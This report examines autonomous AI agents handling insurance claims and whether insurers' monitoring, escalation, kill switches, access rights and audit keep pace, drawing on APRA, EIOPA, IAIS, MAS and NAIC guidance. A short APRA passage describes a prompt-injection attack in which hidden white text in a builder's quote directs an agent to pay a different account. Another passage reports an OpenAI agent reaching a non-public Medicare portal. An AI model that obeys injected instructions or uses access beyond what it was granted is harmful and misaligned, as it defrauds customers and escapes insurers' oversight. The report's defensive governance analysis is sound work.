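# Autonomous AI in insurance operations and the lag in the controls around it

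## How insurers use autonomous AI and where the controls sit

Autonomous AI systems in insurance handle policies and claims with little or no human input between steps. They take over work that an insurer's staff used to do or check, so the controls that catch mistakes have to change too. Supervisors and insurers disagree about whether those controls have changed.

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays those who suffer a covered loss. Underwriters decide whether to accept an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Claims handlers decide whether a policy covers a reported loss and how much the insurer owes. Customer service staff handle questions, renewals, changes and complaints. Insurers now use AI in all three areas. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the association of US state insurance regulators, mentions models that score risks for pricing,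 tools that estimate repair costs from photographs, fraud detection, and chatbots that answer common questions at any hour.

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It is separate from the risks that customers pay the insurer to carry. If a storm damages 5,000 roofs, premiums are meant to cover the claims, but paying for one of those roofs twice, or refusing a valid claim because a program read the wrong date, is an operational failure. A control is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects an error, such as a payment limit, a sample check or a second signature. Some controls in claims departments were never written down. For example, a handler who read the file would notice that the repair invoice was older than the storm. If software reads the file instead, that check is lost unless someone builds it into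 the new process.

### What each kind of automation can do alone

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, it might pay any claim under €100 for spoiled food if the policy is in force and the customer has made no other claim this year. It can finish a case without a person, but only if the programmer foresaw that kind of case. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), contrasts these hand-written rules with AI systems, which learn patterns from very large data sets.

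A predictive model turns data about a claim or an applicant into a number or a category, such as a 7% chance of fraud. A rule or a person then has to act on the result. Generative AI produces new content, most often text. It can read a plumber's report and draft a letter to the customer, but it cannot send the letter on its own. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (Hatzesberger and Nonneman, 2025) makes the same distinction between older predictive models and generative ones. Insurance Copilot, an assistant for claims staff at the German insurer Allianz, flags points that a handler might miss, but the handler verifies them and decides on cover and payment.

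An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using other software, with little or no human input between steps. It may run on the same language model that an insurer uses to draft letters, but the agent also has access to the insurer's policy records, fraud scores and perhaps its payment system. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* reports that insurers are testing underwriting agents that read brokers' submissions, compare them with outside data and flag gaps before an underwriter decides.

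An insurer's simpler systems can decide more on their own than its advanced ones, as two examples from Allianz show. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, in which seven agents work on Australian claims for spoiled food of up to AUD 500. The agents check the cover, match the claim to a weather event, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. A person then makes the payment decision. The group's German pet insurance uses simpler technology. Software extracts the text from an invoice, and models compare the fields with the policy. Yet Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that 49.7% of pet claims there went through straight-through processing in 2025, meaning they were handled from start to finish with no human involvement.

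### One claim, from first message to payment

Suppose a pipe bursts under a customer's kitchen sink, and her insurer uses an AI agent to handle the claim from start to finish. She uploads photos of the swollen cupboards, a plumber's report and a builder's quote for €4,200 to the insurer's website. Her policy covers a sudden escape of water but excludes slow leaks. It has an excess of €250, which is the part of any loss she must pay herself. The correct payment is therefore €3,950.

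At intake, the AI agent asks the claimant what happened and when, opens a file and matches it to a policy. If the agent records the date of her message as the date of the loss, and the policy lapsed between the two dates, a valid claim will look invalid. A simple control is a message that shows her the recorded facts and asks her to correct any errors.

Next, the agent reads the documents and extracts fields such as cause, date and amount. The plumber has written that a joint failed and that the pipe showed some old corrosion, but the agent records the cause as long-standing corrosion. Such errors are easy to make. Hatzesberger and Nonneman had a small OpenAI model from July 2024 extract the injured body part and the cause of injury from synthetic workers' compensation claims. On a sample of 100 claims that they labelled themselves, the model put 91% of the body parts and 83% of the causes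 in the right category. Because the model is old, these rates illustrate the type of error but not how often it happens now. A format check would have missed the wrong answers, because the set-up guaranteed that every answer came back in the required format. A better control compares the documents with one another and sends the file to a person if they conflict.

To check coverage, the agent compares the recorded cause with the policy wording. If the leak is recorded as "long-standing", the agent applies the exclusion for slow leaks, and the customer stands to lose €3,950. If a slow leak is recorded as sudden, the insurer pays for a loss the policy doesn't cover, and other customers bear the cost in their premiums. The insurer can require the agent to cite the clause it applied and the sentence in the evidence that triggered it, so that a handler can quickly compare the two.

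The next step is the fraud check, where a false alarm leaves an honest customer waiting under suspicion and a missed fraud costs the insurer money. Investigators review the claims that the model flags. They also need to review a random sample of those it passed, because reviewing only flagged claims can't reveal what the model missed.

Valuation errors can go unnoticed. If the agent works from a price list that predates a rise in builders' rates, it may offer €2,900 for a €4,200 job, leaving the customer to pay the difference or dispute the offer. Insurers can catch large errors with a tolerance band, which sends any figure far from the quote to a person. Small, persistent errors show up only months later, when the insurer compares its offers with final repair bills.

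Last, the agent pays or refuses the claim. It may pay twice, or pay into an account that a thief substituted for the customer's. A payment limit, a duplicate check and a match between the account and the customer's name guard against these risks, provided they run in software that the agent cannot alter. A refusal is an adverse decision (one that goes against the customer), as is a reduced payment or a declined application. The usual controls on adverse decisions are review by a person before the letter goes out, reasons in the letter and a route for complaints.

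Each step relies on the output of earlier steps, which weakens the later controls. In the example, the coverage check applied the exclusion correctly, but to a false fact. A reviewer who sees only a summary saying "long-standing corrosion, exclusion applies" has no reason to object. In Project Nemo, too, an agent writes the summary for the person who decides, and how much that person can catch depends on whether they also open the documents.

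The hypothetical insurer's agent makes 10,000 claim decisions a day, or 3.65 million a year. An error rate of 0.1% produces ten wrong decisions a day, and a rate of 1% produces a hundred. If each of the six steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 94.1% of claims (0.99 to the sixth power) have no errors, and about 585 claims a day have at least one. Real errors are not independent, which is often worse, because an agent that misreads a common phrase is likely to misread it in file after file, while a tired handler misreads one plumber's report.

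### The controls around the agent

In the European Union, the hypothetical agent would fall outside the high-risk class of the AI Act, whose insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) sets out what EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, expects for systems that the Act leaves to existing insurance law. In its comments on the draft, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) objected to the implied ranking of risks, pointing out that automated claims handling in property and casualty insurance may also pose significant risks to customers.

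Monitoring means watching a system's behaviour and results in use to catch faults. The hypothetical insurer might track the refusal rate, the average payment and the share of cases that reach staff. One such fault is model drift, a change in a model's accuracy or behaviour over time because the data, the surroundings or the model changed. Allianz uses dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes. Such a comparison will expose many overpayments, because the repair bill eventually arrives. It detects wrong refusals much less reliably, because if the customer gives up, the recorded outcome is a refusal, which matches the agent's output.

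Escalation passes a case from the AI system to a person when a rule or threshold requires it. The agent in the example might escalate every payment above €5,000 and every proposed refusal. Allianz's pet insurance sends staff the cases in which the system's confidence is low, but this rule misses cases in which the system misreads a report with high confidence. A rule that escalates every refusal doesn't depend on the system's confidence, so it would have sent the burst pipe claim to a handler.

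The control at the handler's desk is human override, which means a person can change or stop an AI system's decision and has the time and information to do so. A handler with a "reverse" button but only ninety seconds and a one-line summary can't use it properly. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which is called automation bias.

Insurers divide control among three lines of defence: the business that takes the risk, the risk function that challenges it, and the internal audit function that checks both. In the example, the claims department runs the agent, sets the €5,000 threshold and answers for the results. Risk managers ask why the figure is €5,000 and whether anyone tested the agent on leaks. Internal auditors check closed files to see whether the refusals really went to a person. EIOPA makes the board responsible for the overall use of AI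 and expects the compliance and audit functions to verify that it is lawful. The actuarial function looks after the controls in its own field. IAIS wants the people who oversee a model to be independent of those who develop it. Similarly, a claims manager with a target for processing times is a poor judge of whether the agent refuses too quickly.

Assurance is independent testing that controls exist and work. A manual can show that a stop switch exists, but testing it means using it on a working day and counting the payments that still go out. To check the agent's decisions, a tester can submit 200 prepared claims with known answers, including some with forged invoices. A pass applies only to that version of the agent on that day. Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn that a language model's output can vary from run to run even at the setting that should minimise randomness, and a supplier may change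 the model the week after the test.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) discuss three models of human oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. As the terms are usually used, a person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, a person on the loop supervises many decisions and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person in command decides whether to use the system at all and for what. Approval can stop an error before it does harm, while supervision mostly corrects harm afterwards and relies on monitoring to show the supervisor where to look. Companies use the terms loosely. Allianz uses "human-in-the-loop" for Project Nemo to mean a professional who confirms each payout, but in its statement of AI principles to mean designated people who monitor a system and can intervene, which is supervision. When Allianz discusses the Australian claims in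 that statement, it mentions that potential rejections go to experienced handlers but does not repeat that a person decides every payment.

### Control lag

Control lag is the gap between what an insurer lets an AI system do and what the insurer can observe, check, stop and reverse. The lag can grow without any fault in the system, for example when the claims department raises an AI agent's payment limit from €500 to €5,000 but leaves the sample check unchanged.

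The example of the plumber's report shows the forms it takes. Suppose this insurer lets the agent send refusals without review, and a supplier updates the language model on a Monday. From then on, the agent often takes a mention of corrosion as proof of a slow leak. Of the 10,000 daily decisions, 200 concern leaks, and 20 of those now end in a wrong refusal.

The insurer may be unable to see the fault. The refusal rate rises by ten percentage points among leak claims but by only 0.2 points across all claims, which looks like ordinary variation, so an insurer will notice only if it plots leak claims separately. APRA (2026), the Australian prudential supervisor, examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees and found that few had continuous monitoring or validation that could detect drift and similar failures promptly.

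An insurer may also be unable to review enough cases to notice a problem. If its AI decides 10,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses 20 of them, a random daily check of 100 closed claims will include one wrong refusal every five days on average. Staff are unlikely to see a pattern in a single odd refusal. Reading every file at three minutes each would take 500 hours of staff time a day.

Suppose an insurer takes ten days to discover that its AI agent is wrongly refusing claims. By then 200 customers have been wrongly refused, and the insurer needs to stop the system quickly. But claims keep arriving at 10,000 a day, and the handlers who once dealt with them have moved to other jobs. Without a fallback, a tested way to keep a service running when the AI system is stopped or unavailable, managers will hesitate while the agent goes on refusing claims. IAIS suggests kill switches that halt a system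 under conditions fixed beforehand, and regular tests of plans to return to manual work. A kill switch helps little if nobody is measuring the condition that should trigger it.

The insurer still cannot undo the result. To find the 200 customers, it needs logs of how the agent read each document, because it cannot tell which refusals were wrong from a record of the decisions alone. Some customers will have borrowed money for the repair or thrown away the cupboards that proved the damage. The insurer's ordinary complaints procedure, which EIOPA considers normally sufficient for redress, may be enough for customers who complain, but the others depend on the insurer to find them.

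### The four positions

Supervisors such as APRA hold that controls such as monitoring and assurance have fallen behind the adoption of AI, and that insurers must bring them up to date. Insurers' associations answer that existing rules suffice. Insurance Europe argues that new obligations would add nothing to consumer protection and could severely hamper innovation, and *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025), from the global federation GFIA, warns that overly prescriptive guidance quickly becomes obsolete. Some want a person to make, and answer for, any decision that seriously affects a customer, especially a refusal. Others favour controls built into the system, such as payment caps, narrow permissions and automatic stops that work at the agent's speed, because there are too many decisions for staff to read.

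These positions differ on four questions of fact. The first is how much autonomy insurers have put into production. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), relying on insurers' own reports, describes AI that works most often under human oversight, which would make the gap smaller than the supervisors fear. The second is whether human reviewers catch errors when they handle many cases. If they don't, requiring a human decision protects nobody. The third and fourth, also open, are whether periodic testing detects an agent's failures and whether an insurer can stop or replace a supplier's AI.

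## The supervisors' case that controls have fallen behind

Supervisors who think controls have fallen behind complain that many insurers have yet to work out what their existing legal duty to manage operational risk requires once software reads the claim file. That duty applies whatever technology an insurer uses, so these supervisors mostly don't ask for new rules.

The most detailed evidence comes from APRA, which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and the superannuation trustees that run its pension funds. In late 2025 it examined a selection of the largest firms in all three industries, and on 30 April 2026 it wrote to every firm it regulates, describing the weaknesses it had found. Many firms were testing or introducing AI in areas such as claims triage (sending each incoming claim to the right team), fraud detection and customer service. Most accepted that APRA's existing standards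 apply to AI, but few had set up working governance to apply them.

APRA blames several of the gaps on a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology". An ordinary claims program behaves the same way until a programmer changes it, so an insurer can test and approve it once. That isn't enough for a language model, because its answers vary and its accuracy can drift.

### What APRA found and what it expects

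APRA found that boards were keen on the benefits of AI, but many were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to question it. It also found that boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. If a supplier told the board of the hypothetical insurer that its AI agent reads 95% of documents correctly, someone would need to ask what happens to the customers whose documents it misreads.

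APRA expects boards, at a minimum, to understand AI well enough to challenge management and to oversee a strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite. The strategy should include clear triggers for action when a system doesn't work as expected. In the burst pipe example, a trigger set at a rise of five percentage points in the refusal rate for any type of claim would have stopped the agent within days. The same trigger on the overall refusal rate would never have fired, because leak claims are a small share of the total.

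APRA saw weak monitoring of how models behaved after deployment, and weak procedures for changing or retiring them. Retirement matters because an old fraud model can keep feeding scores to newer systems long after the team that built it has left. APRA's minimum expectations include an inventory of AI tools and their uses, and clear ownership of each system from design to decommissioning. The inventory has to come first, because an insurer can't monitor a system it doesn't know it has. Monitoring should be continuous and proportionate to the importance of the use, including its possible effect on customers. The hypothetical insurer would therefore watch the agent that refuses claims much more closely than a tool that summarises staff meetings.

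APRA also expects human involvement in high-risk decisions. It does not define "high-risk", and it does not specify whether a person must approve each decision or may supervise many at once. An insurer could fully accept the expectation and still let its agent send refusals, if it decided that refusing to cover a kitchen repair was not a high-risk decision.

Access rights are harder to manage for AI agents than for staff. A claims handler has her own login and a role that fixes what she can see and change, and a manager removes her access when she leaves. APRA found that firms had not yet adapted these arrangements to nonhuman users such as AI agents. If the hypothetical insurer gives its agent a senior handler's access because that is the quickest way to get it working, the agent can read every customer's file, change bank details and release payments, thousands of times a day.

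Broad access is also useful to an attacker. APRA's list of common attack routes includes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the manipulation of autonomous agents. An attacker might add a line of white text to a builder's quote telling the agent to pay into a different account, and an agent with a senior handler's access could do so. APRA calls for strong management of privileged access (rights beyond those of an ordinary user), controls over what agents and automated workflows can do, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Under such controls, the burst pipe agent could be limited to reading one customer's file while her claim is open, and blocked from changing bank details.

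Staff were also using AI tools outside the approved controls. APRA found that firms often relied on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards, and lacked technical restrictions that would have prevented it. APRA's view here is close to that of people who want controls built into the system.

Change control is the procedure by which a firm records, tests and approves changes to its software before they go live. Programmers who use AI produce more code, faster, and APRA found that this was straining the procedure. The procedure may also never start when a supplier updates the language model behind the burst pipe agent, because the insurer itself has altered nothing. APRA found limited evidence of contract terms that dealt specifically with model updates.

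In response, APRA expects firms to use recognised control frameworks and change control for AI, to test the security of AI-generated code, and to assess risks before deployment and throughout a system's life. The hypothetical insurer could require its supplier to give notice of each update, then run the 200 prepared claims through the new version before letting it handle real ones. That test would probably have exposed the misreading of "corrosion" if the test set included a few plumber's reports that mentioned it.

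APRA said that many risk and internal audit functions lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, particularly AI agents, automated decisions and AI-assisted code. Their work often lagged behind deployment. It was also fragmented, which can leave a gap even if every specialist does a good job. For example, one team might confirm that the burst pipe agent stores personal data lawfully, and another that hackers can't easily break into it, while nobody checks whether it refuses valid claims.

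APRA expects both functions to be technically able to assess AI systems independently, and it wants assurance to cover security, data governance, model performance, resilience, privacy and the treatment of customers together. It considers occasional tests and samples ill-suited to models whose behaviour changes over time. Hiring one data scientist for the audit department would not meet the expectation of independent assessment if she had no access to the agent's logs or had helped to build the agent.

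### How far the evidence goes

APRA's findings carry more weight than most surveys of AI governance because a supervisor can demand documents and question executives. Its choice of large firms also helps its case, because if insurers with big audit departments can't examine an AI agent, smaller ones are unlikely to do better. But smaller insurers may have fewer agents to examine.

APRA did not publish how many firms it examined or how many were insurers, and it used words such as "few", "many" and "some" without counts. It also did not report the three industries separately, so weak monitoring may have been more or less common at insurers than at banks. The letter is good evidence that the weaknesses exist at some large financial firms, but it gives little indication of how common they are in insurance.

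APRA's letter reported missing and immature controls, which supports the claim that some firms can't properly see what their AI systems do. It didn't report how many claims those systems had wrongly refused or how much money firms had lost either, so it doesn't establish how often the systems do harm. An insurer with poor monitoring may be running an excellent model, but it would have trouble showing that. The lack of reported losses is weak reassurance when firms lack the monitoring that would reveal them.

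The uses that APRA named include claims triage, which decides where a claim goes. A handler may still decide whether to pay it. If most insurers in the group were using AI in this way, control lag was smaller than at the hypothetical insurer, whose agent settles claims alone.

### Why supervisors point to existing duties

When it released the letter, APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage" but expected firms to make significant progress in closing the gap between the power of their technology and their ability to monitor and control it. It referred them to its standards on information security, operational risk, governance and data risk. Insurers' associations argue that existing rules suffice, and APRA largely agrees, but it has a lower opinion than they do of how well firms follow those rules.

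The case is clearest in CPS 230, APRA's operational risk standard, which took effect in July 2025. A firm must identify its critical operations, set limits on how much disruption to each it will tolerate, and manage the suppliers those operations depend on. The standard lists claims processing as a critical operation for insurers unless they can justify leaving it out. So even without a rule written for AI agents, the hypothetical insurer already has to know how long its customers can wait if it switches the agent off, and whether its remaining handlers could keep the service going within that limit.

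A legal analysis published on Mondaq applies the same reasoning to other standards. CPS 234, on information security, requires protection that matches the size and extent of the threats, so the duty grows as attackers get better tools. CPS 510 places requirements on the board, and the Financial Accountability Regime holds individual executives responsible. The analysis adds that directors' general duty of care under company law extends to AI as a source of material risk. It argues that a director who relied on an AI recommendation without understanding its limits could probably not claim the legal protection for honest business judgments.

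General duties like these have an advantage over detailed rules when a technology changes quickly. A rule requiring insurers to test "chatbots" every six months would already poorly suit agents that open files and pay claims, but a duty to keep disruption to claims processing at a tolerable level still applies.

Compliance is the weak point. Six months before the letter, APRA member Smith (2025) argued in the speech *A time-tested approach for a new world of technological risks* that banks, insurers and pension funds had effectively become technology companies. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *APRA speech a time-tested approach for a new world of technological risks* (2025), 91% of the firms in APRA's latest survey rated cyber security as a critical or high risk. Yet when APRA had firms assessed against CPS 234, it found weaknesses across the sector. Firms had not fully identified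 and classified their information assets, and they did not regularly test their incident response plans.

These older failings support the supervisors' argument because they show that a firm can lack basic controls even when the rule requiring them is clear. A firm without a full list of its information assets will struggle to make a full list of its AI systems, and a new rule requiring one wouldn't solve the problem. But the failings also raise the question of why another reminder would work when CPS 234 has applied since 2019.

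Supervisors have to say that they will do more than remind firms of their existing duties. APRA warned in its letter that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. It left open whether it would later change its policy. *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reports that APRA's corporate plan includes work on AI governance, reviews of CPS 230, and a commitment to keep the overall regulatory burden broadly flat by cutting duplicate reporting. If those reviews are light, the case for relying on existing duties is much weaker.

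The supervisors do not expect firms to prevent every failure. In the May edition of its System Risk Outlook, a regular survey of threats to Australia's financial system, APRA (2026) rejected a "safety at all costs" approach, arguing that a zero-failure regime would severely restrict the risks firms can take. This implies that some rate of wrong decisions by an insurer's AI agent is tolerable. APRA hasn't given such a rate for claims, so each insurer must choose and defend its own.

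### What has happened since the letter

ASIC, the Australian regulator that oversees how financial firms treat their customers, published its own letter on advanced AI and cyber security on 8 May 2026. According to Mondaq, ASIC required firms to put the letter before their boards and risk committees. That leaves a record, so a director can't easily claim later that nobody raised the subject.

In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine industry meetings, which more than 600 people from over 380 organisations attended. *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026), published on 27 August, summarises the discussions. Participants worried most about attackers using frontier AI, the most capable models available, to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The regulators also noted that increasingly autonomous agents could take unintended actions even without an attacker.

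Participants regarded governance and escalation as pressure points. By escalation they meant an employee finding the executive or director who can authorise a shutdown during an incident. This differs from the rules by which an AI system passes a claim to a handler, though one incident can involve both. If the burst pipe agent begins to refuse valid claims, a handler may notice the pattern but not know who is allowed to stop the agent.

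APRA and ASIC suggest that boards ask whether the firm has decided in advance who can order a shutdown, and whether it has tested that decision under pressure. If people would be debating the decision for the first time during an incident, the regulators want the firm to treat this as a priority gap. They look for evidence of preparedness in tested escalation routes, crisis exercises and fallback arrangements that work quickly.

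The paper is weaker evidence that controls have fallen behind than the number of participants might suggest, because APRA and ASIC were summarising what people said in meetings mainly about cyber resilience. They did not report how many insurers had tested a shutdown, or whether anyone had checked an AI system's refusals. The paper adds practical detail to APRA's expectations, but the finding that monitoring and audit lag behind adoption still depends mainly on the late 2025 examination.

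By November, APRA's public assessment had become more pessimistic. Wood (2026) reports in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags* that APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated. UA.News, relaying a report by ABC News Australia, writes in *Australia's regulator to conduct AI risk stress tests* that Lonsdale also said large institutions were not yet adequately prepared for the growing risks from AI, and that AI stress tests are planned for 2027. According to UA.News, the November System Risk Outlook identifies AI as a source of shocks to the financial system and focuses on models that can find software vulnerabilities and automate cyber tasks.

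Lonsdale's remarks suggest that the gap remained six months after the letter. They are a supervisor's judgement, though, and came with no published measurement of insurers. Some of the deterioration came from outside the firms. If attackers improve faster than an insurer does, the insurer may be less well prepared in November than in April despite working hard on its controls. That would be little evidence about whether its claims agent refuses the right claims.

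*ASIC's 2027 Enforcement Priorities* (2026), an article by the law firm Kennedys, reports that ASIC will focus on consumer harm from poorly implemented technology, including AI and automated systems. The firm interprets this as a move from monitoring to active enforcement and considers AI in claims assessment and handling to be clearly within ASIC's remit. ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, said that access to human review remains important for customers pursuing an insurance claim. Review on request is a weaker safeguard than having a person decide every refusal, because some customers will never request it.

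Australia may also go beyond existing duties. According to UA.News, the government announced mandatory AI safeguards and stricter reporting rules after an OpenAI agent gained access in June 2026 to a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Any fines would fall on technology companies. The rules could give insurers better information about the models they buy, but insurers would still have to supervise their own claims processes.

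### EIOPA's Opinion and its proportionality test

EIOPA took a similar approach in Europe before APRA wrote its letter. It addressed its Opinion on AI governance, published on 6 August 2025, to the national authorities that supervise insurers and insurance intermediaries in the EU. The Opinion explains how existing law applies to AI and creates no new duties. The main laws it covers are the Solvency II directive on insurers' governance and risk management, the Insurance Distribution Directive on the sale of insurance, and DORA, the regulation on digital resilience.

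The Opinion covers claims agents like the one in the burst pipe example, as well as most fraud models, customer service chatbots and pricing models for home or motor insurance, because the EU AI Act neither prohibits them nor classes them as high-risk. These systems differ greatly in the harm they can do, and EIOPA asks insurers to apply a two-step proportionality test.

An insurer first assesses a system's possible impact. It considers how many customers the system affects and whether any are vulnerable, how sensitive the data are, how autonomously the system acts, and whether it deals with customers or only supports staff. It also considers possible discrimination and the effects on its own business, such as an interruption to a critical activity. It then chooses controls that match that impact. The burst pipe agent should rank high because it affects thousands of customers, acts alone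 and can leave a customer with a ruined kitchen and no money to repair it. A tool that drafts agendas for staff meetings would rank low and need little beyond ordinary IT controls.

If an insurer can't fully explain how a complex model reaches its results, EIOPA allows it to limit the risk with tighter human oversight or other safeguards. This flexibility is sensible in principle, since no insurer can fully explain how a large language model produces a sentence. But it puts a heavy load on the claims handler, who may have to decide the claim afresh because she can't see why the agent refused it.

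Another weakness of the test is that the insurer grades its own systems. A claims department that wants fast approval has a reason to describe an agent as a support tool, and the resulting low grade justifies light controls. The risk function can challenge the grade, and a supervisor can ask how the insurer reached it, but only if someone knows the system well enough to notice that the description is wrong. APRA's finding about audit skills is relevant here, though it concerns Australian firms.

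EIOPA asks insurers to record the data they used to train and test a system and the methods they used to build it, so that others can reproduce and trace the results. An insurer that rents a language model usually won't have the training data, but it can still record the model's version and instructions, the tests the model passed and the evidence it cited in each case. With those records, the hypothetical insurer could search for every leak claim in which the agent had treated a mention of corrosion as proof of a slow leak.

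EIOPA uses "human oversight" to cover the whole life of a system, not only a handler's power to reverse a decision. Everyone involved, from the board to the staff who work with the outputs, needs suitable training. EIOPA does not require a person to approve every adverse decision, so an insurer could meet its expectations with a well-supervised agent that refuses some claims on its own, if the impact assessment and the other safeguards supported that choice.

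On redress, EIOPA relies mainly on the insurer's ordinary complaints procedure, but it also wants explanations suited to the person receiving them. A customer who reads only "claim declined under exclusion 4.2" can complain, but she doesn't know that the agent misread her plumber's report. If the insurer explains that the agent recorded the leak as long-standing because the report mentions corrosion, she can point to the report's sentence about the failed joint.

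In 2027, two years after publishing the Opinion, EIOPA intends to examine how national supervisors apply it. Until then, its effect depends largely on how each supervisor uses it. One might ask an insurer for its impact assessments and logs, while another might accept a policy document.

### The IAIS paper and Singapore's guidelines

The IAIS application paper of July 2025 advises supervisors in many countries, with very different laws and markets. It explains how to apply the association's existing principles and sets no new standards. The IAIS cannot fine insurers, and each national supervisor decides how much of the advice to adopt. The paper groups its advice under governance and accountability; robustness and security; transparency and explainability; and fairness, ethics and redress.

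Its suggestion of kill switches and tested plans for returning to manual work gives more practical detail than much of the Opinion. It also fits the supervisors' argument about existing duties, because the principles already require an insurer to have effective risk management and internal controls. A supervisor in a country without an AI law can therefore still ask an insurer to show that it can halt its claims agent. Shared advice of this kind could also reduce conflicting demands on an insurer that operates in ten countries, but only if the ten supervisors interpret it alike.

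In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, opened a consultation on guidelines specifically for AI. The draft applies to financial institutions generally, including insurers, and covers generative AI and AI agents as well as older models. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate the importance of each by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Controls over data, testing, human oversight, monitoring and changes would depend on that rating.

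Reliance is useful to measure separately because an insurer may be unable to work without a fairly simple model that reads every incoming claim, even if any single mistake by the model may do only modest harm. The MAS proposed a transition period of 12 months after the final guidelines appear. In May 2026 APRA described the MAS as still consulting with industry, so the draft showed what the MAS wanted but did not yet set expectations for insurers. A breach of MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but it can affect how the authority judges a firm's risks.

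### Where the supervisors agree and differ

All four bodies want boards to take responsibility for AI, and they want controls that cover a system's whole life and are stricter for systems that could do more harm. They expect an insurer to manage the models it buys as well as those it builds. None of them asks for human approval of every automated decision.

APRA reported weaknesses it had found inside firms, while EIOPA, the IAIS and the MAS mainly described what good control looks like. Their agreement about the standard does not confirm that insurers fall short of it. Insurers in Europe told EIOPA that their AI works mostly under human oversight. They may have supervised their systems more closely than the Australian firms did, or they may have overstated their oversight. A count of insurers whose staff had stopped a system or reversed its decisions would help show which is true, but none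 of the four supervisors has published one.

The supervisors also have different priorities. APRA protects the soundness of financial firms, and its letter sets detailed expectations on access for AI agents, fallback and security. It sets none on redress for customers after a wrong refusal, which in Australia is mainly ASIC's concern. EIOPA and the IAIS each cover both soundness and fair treatment in one document. An insurer that followed only APRA's letter could have an agent that is secure, well documented and easy to switch off, but no plan for finding and paying customers the agent had wrongly refused.

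The supervisors also differ in their choice of legal instrument. APRA, EIOPA and the IAIS apply general duties to AI, while the MAS is drafting guidelines specific to AI. The MAS approach gives insurers a clearer list of things to do and auditors something definite to check. But insurers may complete the list without thinking beyond it, or the list may become outdated. APRA's approach avoids both problems but relies more on the judgement of boards and auditors, whose knowledge of AI APRA found lacking.

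## The insurers' case that existing rules suffice

Insurers' associations argue that existing law holds insurers responsible for their claim decisions, whether a claims handler or an AI agent made them. If so, extra examinations repeat work that regulators and insurers already do, and lead to slower claims and higher premiums for customers. The argument is easiest to follow in the United States, where state regulators first explained how existing law applies to AI and then spent much of 2026 testing a new set of questions on insurers.

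### What existing law covers

US states regulate insurance, and most have unfair claims practices laws based on a model text from the NAIC. Under that text, an insurer must conduct a reasonable investigation before refusing a claim and promptly give a reasonable explanation if it refuses. Neither duty depends on how the insurer reached its decision. If the hypothetical insurer's agent refuses the burst pipe claim because it misread the plumber's report, the insurer can't excuse itself by blaming the software.

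The model text covers conduct that is flagrant, or frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. That test suits AI errors quite well, because an agent that wrongly refuses 20 leak claims a day would refuse 7,300 in a year, which an examiner could reasonably call such a practice.

Insurers can also cover AI within their existing risk management. Larger US insurers already give regulators an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), which describes their main risks and the capital they need to survive them. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, told an NAIC working group in August 2026 that AI does not create a separate category of risk. According to the minutes published by the NAIC (2026), he places claims-handling errors under operational risk, and AI that affects prices under product and underwriting risk. California's new requirements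 similarly treat AI as one more threat to an insurer's finances. Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that insurers there will have to assess how AI could affect their finances, alongside climate risks and cyber threats.

The associations also have a serious point that caution can harm customers. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's handlers wrongly refuse 0.3% of claims and its agent would wrongly refuse 0.2%. At 10,000 decisions a day, the handlers wrongly refuse 30 claims and the agent would wrongly refuse 20. If a further round of approvals delays the agent by a year, 3,650 more customers are wrongly refused, and everyone else waits longer for their money. A customer without a working kitchen may have to borrow for repairs if a correct payment arrives a month late. Checking every file by hand is also expensive, because the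 500 hours a day would occupy about 67 full-time handlers, who are paid out of premiums.

This calculation is the best argument against new controls, but it only works if the insurer's existing controls measure both error rates. Wrong refusals are hard to count, so an insurer with poor monitoring could have an agent that wrongly refuses 2% of claims and still believe that delay does more harm.

### The Model Bulletin

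In December 2023 the NAIC adopted its Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers. A bulletin is a notice in which a state's insurance department tells insurers how it interprets the law. The NAIC has no power to make law, so the model bulletin takes effect only in states whose departments issue it.

Under the Bulletin, regulators expect each insurer to have a written programme for the responsible use of AI in decisions that insurance law governs. The programme should cover each system from design to retirement. It should make senior managers responsible to the board, and describe how the insurer tests its systems, checks their data and watches for model drift. Controls should be stricter where a mistake could do customers more harm. An insurer that buys an AI system remains responsible for the results, so regulators also expect it to vet the supplier and, where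 appropriate, seek contract terms that allow audits and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators.

The Bulletin allows an insurer without such a programme to show in other ways that it complies with insurance law, so lacking one is not in itself illegal. But a department can ask for the programme during an investigation, and an insurer with nothing in writing would have to explain how it controls its agent.

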